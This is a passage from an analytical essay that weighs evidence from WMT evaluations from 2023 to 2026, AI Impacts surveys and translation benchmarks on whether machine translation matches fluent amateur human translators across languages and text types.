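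Some of the data for a more direct test exist. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) used four human translations of the same English news into Czech, ranging from ones by ordinary agencies to ones by translation scholars. Translation students, professionals, and laymen who knew both languages had each corrected these translations. To find which versions work best as references for automatic scores of machine translation, Zouhar and Bojar measured how well the resulting scores agreed with human ratings. The laymen's corrections improved agreement by 0.011 to 0.019 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about as much as the professionals' corrections did (0.002 to 0.025).

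This does not mean that the laymen translated as well as professionals, because they were correcting existing translations. A good reference is also not always a good translation. The scholars' versions worked less well as references than a good agency's because the scholars restructured sentences more freely. Comparing the machines with laymen who translate the same articles from scratch would be far more informative.

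### The human references of WMT 2023

WMT did not test amateurs either, but by 2023 its test sets covered product reviews, social media posts, manuals and meeting transcripts as well as news, in a different mix for each language (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)*). The organisers entered GPT-4 themselves, with five sample translations in its instructions. Raters, many of them professional translators or linguists, saw each translated passage in context next to the original and scored it from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues published rankings for eight translation directions.

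| Direction | Human reference | GPT-4 | Highest machine score | Human against machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 | Tie |
| English to German | 87.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | Tie |
| English to Czech | 85.4 | 81.8 | 84.1 | Human ahead |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 83.2 | 83.6 | 83.7 | Tie |
| Chinese to English | 76.1 | 80.9 | 82.9 | Machines ahead |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.2 | Tie |
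| Japanese to English | 80.4 | 81.3 | 81.3 | Machine ahead |
| English to Japanese | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.5 | Tie |

A tie means that at least one machine did not score significantly below the human translation. From English to Japanese, that machine was an online service with an average score of 78.8, and the human translation scored significantly higher than GPT-4. English to Czech was the only direction in which the human translation beat every machine.

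Ties have the same weakness here as in Microsoft's parity claim of 2018. Kocmi and colleagues say that their roughly 1,500 ratings per system may be too few to separate close competitors. For two directions, they could compare the results with MQM. From English to German, where the raters had scored GPT-4 slightly above the human, the annotators gave the human 2.96 penalty points and GPT-4 3.72. So the tie hid a real gap, though a much smaller one than before. GPT-4 had about 26% more penalty points than the human, whereas the best system of 2020 had about 2.7 times as many as the better reference. (The texts and translators differed, so the comparison is rough.)

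MQM scores for Chinese to English confirmed the machines' lead, with 2.31 penalty points for GPT-4 and 4.83 for the human reference translation. Kocmi and colleagues concede that this reference was worse than most of the machine translations. They also suspect that the agency for Hebrew edited machine output, against instructions. Beating a poor reference doesn't show that machines match good professionals. It is more relevant to the fluent-amateur milestone, since a paid translation with about twice GPT-4's penalty points may well be no better than an amateur's. But nobody knows whether the Chinese-to-English translator lacked skill or was in a hurry.

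The English-to-Czech result is the least favourable to machine translation, but even there the best system scored only 1.3 points out of 100 below professional translators. An untrained bilingual person could easily score lower than that system.

Kocmi and colleagues still put "not quite there yet" in the title of their 2023 findings, and the organisers of WMT 2024 likewise held that machine translation was not solved. The 2023 assessment was based partly on specially designed tests, in which GPT-4 did considerably worse than the best systems at translating English legal texts into German. It also often missed that a speaker was a woman, which matters in German, where "I am a teacher" has a masculine and a feminine form. But it was clearly the best system at translating misspelled and abbreviated online comments. A fluent amateur would probably struggle with a court judgment too, but would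 seldom get the speaker's gender wrong when the text made it clear. A system can therefore translate as well as a fluent amateur long before the organisers of WMT would call the problem solved.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked researchers the same question again in 2022 and in October 2023. In the 2022 survey, the median date under the fixed-probabilities framing moved to 2027.

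AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%. Each task received around 250 answers, compared with 42 for translation in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the tasks that the aggregate forecast put more than ten years away. Translation is not among them, so the forecast gave AI at least even odds of achieving it by 2033. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average date moved one year earlier.

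The surveys cannot show whether researchers thought machines had already reached the milestone, even when the forecast date was in the future. Grace and colleagues kept all the tasks from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them, and asked only how many years remained. Respondents who considered the task done could enter very small numbers in the fixed-probabilities framing. In the fixed-years framing, the earliest date was usually ten years away, so an answer of 100% could mean "already done" or "certain by 2033".

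The method of combining answers also pushes the date into the future. Every fitted gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey, so the aggregate forecast could not reach 50% before that day, even if every respondent thought machines had already met the milestone. Suppose 40% of respondents thought so and their curves rose to 100% almost at once. The aggregate would then reach 50% only on the date by which the other 60% gave the milestone an average probability of about 17%. If they expected a long wait, that date could be several years away.

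## Whether the result holds for most texts and most popular languages

The milestone requires a system to handle most popular languages and most types of text. The comparisons up to 2024 covered only about ten languages, and much of the text was news. A system could translate Chinese news as well as a fluent amateur and still fail on Bengali or on a thread of jokes.

### Two readings of "most popular languages"

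Languages can be ranked by number of speakers or by demand for translation. By number of speakers, English, Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic, French, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian and Urdu are near the top, and Swahili, Marathi, Telugu and Vietnamese are not far behind. Ranking by demand favours the languages of rich countries and large institutions. Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Arabic and Russian rank high by this measure, and Dutch, Polish and Czech probably rank above Bengali and Urdu.

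The survey's examples fit the second reading better. The question lists Czech beside Chinese and Arabic, though only about 10 million people speak Czech, too few to put it among the fifty largest languages.

Failure in the thousands of languages that neither reading includes would not refute the forecast, because the survey question did not cover them, though it would matter a great deal to the people who speak them. The word "most" also allows a few failures among the popular languages.

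### Human ratings from 2025

In 2025, WMT ran human evaluations for 16 language pairs, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The organisers deliberately made the test hard by using opinion pieces instead of plain English news reports, and by using a program to pick the news, speech and social media texts likely to be hardest to translate. Professional agencies supplied human translations for 15 of the pairs. For most pairs, raters marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For the two pairs that used MQM, the table gives penalty points, so lower is better.

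| Direction | Best machine | Machine score | Professional score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 84.5 | Machine |
| English to Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 82.1 | Machine |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 | Human |
| English to Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 70.5 | Machine |
| English to Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 87.3 | Machine |
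| English to Serbian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 88.7 | Machine |
| English to Italian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | none | |
| English to Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 89.2 | Human |
| English to Korean (MQM) | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 2.5 | 1.9 | Tie |
| English to Bhojpuri | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 92.6 | Machine |
| English to Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 83.1 | Human |
| English to Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 | Human |
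| English to Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 9.6 | Machine |
| Czech to German | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 82.8 | Machine |
| Czech to Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 90.1 | Machine |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4 | 3.5 | Human |

A machine significantly outscored the professional translation in nine of the 16 language pairs and tied with it in one. Some of the professional work was probably poor, since nine machines scored above the Russian translation, and Kocmi and colleagues caution that such translations are not always free of errors. But a fluent amateur would seldom do better than a paid agency on hard text. Where the professionals won, they led by less than five points except in Icelandic, which is not a popular language on either reading. None of the pairs had English as the target, so they provide no evidence about informal writing translated into English,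 where the evidence for GPT-4 was weakest.

The scores are also less precise than they look. One person rated all the Czech output. Chinese had 39 raters, but their scores on the passages they all rated had an average correlation of only 0.23. For Serbian, Kocmi and colleagues report that raters overlooked words that do not exist and marked correct passages as wrong. A researcher with experience as a translator therefore rated 40 of the Serbian documents again, in nine versions each. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored clearly higher than the professional. Of the 15 translations without errors, seven were Gemini's and three were human.

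Rank alone can mislead. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini ranked above the professional translator, but both scored below 10, and Kocmi and colleagues call the quality largely unusable. Either the human translator or the raters must have made serious errors, so the comparison is not evidence for or against parity.

### Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili

Standard Arabic and the Arabic dialects have to be judged separately. Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and use it for news, contracts and most books, but they talk and send messages in dialects. WMT tested the Egyptian dialect. GPT-4.1 came within 1.5 points of the professional translator, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 60.6, and half of the 18 systems that people rated scored below 4. The main problem was that systems tended to write Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian.

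Those low scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the systems translate into Standard Arabic. The systems probably do it well, since they produce Standard Arabic even when asked for a dialect. The amateur is also weaker in Standard Arabic than in most languages, because someone who grew up speaking Arabic at home and went to school in English may never have learned to write it properly. The same person would have translated into Egyptian Arabic better than most systems of 2025, though perhaps not better than GPT-4.1. The systems could easily do worse in dialects with less written text, such as Yemeni.

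WMT 2025 used only automatic scoring for Hindi and Bengali. The nearest human ratings are for Bhojpuri, a relative of Hindi with tens of millions of speakers and far less written text, where Gemini beat the professional by 2.3 points. A model that translates this well into Bhojpuri is unlikely to fail in Hindi, and GPT-4 had already performed comparably to medium-level translators between Chinese and Hindi. The same reasoning applies to Bengali, with somewhat less confidence. The only evidence for Swahili is that systems asked for Maasai often produced Swahili, which shows that they can write it but not how well they translate into it.

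If the most popular languages are those most in demand for translation, the models of 2025 seem to meet the language condition for news, social media and similar texts. If they are the languages with the most speakers, the models probably meet it too, but this is an inference for several large languages of South Asia and Africa.

### The models of 2026

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed results for 16 language pairs from the human ratings of WMT 2026. People translating from scratch had the highest average of all 44 entries. However, only six of the pairs had human translations, and raters scored different entries on different passages, so the apparent reversal from 2025 is uncertain.

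A fairer comparison measures human and machine translations against the team's own entry, which combines machine translations picked largely by an automatic score. On passages with both, the human translation scored 5.7 points above that entry. In the six language pairs with human translations, six strong machine systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged about 5.3 points above it, weighting each pair by its number of passages. The estimate is rough because the two comparisons don't use exactly the same passages, but it puts strong machine systems about level with human translators.

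By the same arithmetic, those six systems average about 83 out of 100 for Indonesian, 84 for Thai, 82 for Kazakh and 77 for Belarusian, where no human translation was available. They average 89 for Japanese. Raters may be stricter in some languages than in others, but these scores give no sign of a collapse in quality outside the usual European and East Asian languages.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, gives scores for more recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored about 95 out of 100 when translating between English and 31 other languages. They scored between 94 and 95 when translating between English and 64 languages with less training data. Microsoft's conventional translation service scored 89 on the first group and 79 on the second. The best models now seem to translate languages with less training data almost as well as the others.

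But two AI models gave those scores, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also came first overall as a translator. Automatic scores have been badly wrong before. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on an earlier Hunyuan model, had the best automatic score for Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) reports how well various methods ranked translations from WMT 2025. The best conventional metric had a rank correlation with human raters of 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, where 0 is chance. AI judges that compared translations in pairs reached 0.23 and 0.31, which is still modest. *Hy-MT3* suggests that the newest models have no obvious gaps across nearly a hundred languages, but it cannot show that they match a fluent amateur in each one.

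### News, conversation, literature and specialist prose

Kocmi and colleagues also break down the best scores of 2025 by type of text. The table lists some of the languages in which a machine came first overall.

| English to | Literature | Speech | Social media | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 98.3 | 83.7 | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| Czech | 96.1 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 89.9 |
| Italian | 87.0 | 71.9 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
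| Russian | 94.8 | 77.0 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Serbian | 98.6 | 89.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |

Social media posts, full of slang and odd spelling, scored about as well as news, and speech scored worst. Systems received automatic transcripts of online videos, which contained errors, and many relied on them even though they could also use the recordings. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on documents that came with video or screenshots and 88.6 on those with text alone. People translating from scratch scored almost the same on speech (83.4) as on everything else (83.8). An amateur who watched the video would probably translate better than a machine that worked from a faulty transcript. But the survey treated speech transcription as a separate milestone, so the low speech scores count only partly against machine translation.

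Surprisingly, literature scored highest. The English text was two chapters of a story from a fan fiction site, about 10,000 words. Agencies translated it, and the raters for Chinese were professional translators and linguists. Kocmi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high scores. They selected the hardest texts for news, speech and social media, but had too few stories to do the same for literature. Also, raters looking for errors may find none in a translation that has lost the author's voice.

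The result does not show that a machine can replace a good literary translator, and on this evidence a machine probably can't. But the milestone only requires matching a fluent amateur. Someone with no training in translation would also struggle to carry a writer's style through two chapters, and is more likely than a professional to settle for flat, correct sentences. An amateur with a good ear for prose might still produce a translation that readers prefer, which error counts would not measure.

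Those chapters, at about 5,000 words each, also tested whether models could translate long texts. The organisers asked language models to translate every document in one go and keep its paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 did this for 97% of documents and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 95%, but Claude 4 did it for only 68% and the small Llama 3.1 8B for 27%. When a model failed, the organisers had it translate one paragraph at a time. The best models can translate a chapter in one go, but raters scored passages of around a hundred words, so a nickname that changes between chapters would barely lower the score. Consistency over long texts is not a strength of amateurs either, since they seldom keep a glossary.

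AI translates some kinds of specialist text better than others. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report by the AI company Cohere, found software text the easiest part of the WMT 2026 test. On 295 software passages, even the patchwork entry that Kanojia and colleagues submitted scored within 0.3 points of a human translator. Medical text is harder. In 2023, GPT-4 made clearly more errors than junior professionals on Chinese biomedical news, and Kocmi and colleagues report that strong systems of 2025 still had trouble with specialist terms. But an untrained bilingual person usually doesn't know such terms either, such as the Czech for a heart valve defect, so a machine can fall well short of a professional on medical text and still match an amateur.

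### Deliberately difficult text and rare serious errors

Average scores can hide failures that a bilingual child would avoid. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) set out to collect such failures in *Last Translation Benchmark*. Contributors wrote 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each with a correct translation and rules that any good translation must satisfy. An example qualified only if about eight or more of ten machine systems broke a rule and a second contributor agreed that the test was fair.

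Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for female nurses when translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." On 911 selected examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied every rule about 40% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 30% and Google Translate about 2%.

Contributors chose the examples to make machines fail, so these figures do not estimate how often machines fail in ordinary use. The human pass rate of nearly 100% is just as artificial, since the same person wrote the translation and the rules. In a separate, more informative check, Zouhar and colleagues had 22 bilingual annotators score translations of 317 examples without seeing the rules. The annotators gave the contributors' translations 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini's 77.0. After they read the rules, their scores changed to 90.8 and 68.1.

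The contributors seem to be mostly researchers who know both languages, not professional translators, so this comparison is closer to the milestone's human standard than most. On text chosen to make machines fail, bilingual people who knew where the difficulty was beat the best model by 4 points, or by 23 if readers knew too. The machine should do much better on ordinary text. The models also seem capable of better translations than they produce by default. When Zouhar and colleagues put the rules into the instructions, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%, though some rules more or less gave away the answer.

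Zouhar and colleagues note that some researchers already claim "layman human parity" for well-resourced languages, while the public still considers machine translation unreliable, possibly because a single critical failure can destroy trust. On this view, average quality is the wrong measure, because a translator who gets 99 medicine leaflets right but gets the dose wrong in the hundredth is worse than one who writes a hundred clumsy but safe ones.

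The WMT 2026 ratings give the objection some force. People translating from scratch made 1.22 errors per passage, 0.30 of them major. Machine translations that people had corrected contained 0.81 errors, 0.36 of them major. If a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, the corrected machine translations are slightly better, with 2.25 penalty points against 2.42. If it counts ten times as much, the human ones win by 3.92 to 4.05. (Raters did not score exactly the same passages for both.)

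But in the same figures, human translators make roughly three major errors in every ten passages, and a fluent amateur would presumably make more. The objection defeats the claim of amateur parity only if machines make serious errors more often than amateurs do, or make worse ones, and examples chosen because machines fail on them can't show that. The objection is a stronger argument against relying on machine translation unchecked, because a machine's mistranslations usually read as smoothly as the sentences around them, while an amateur can say when they are unsure of a word.
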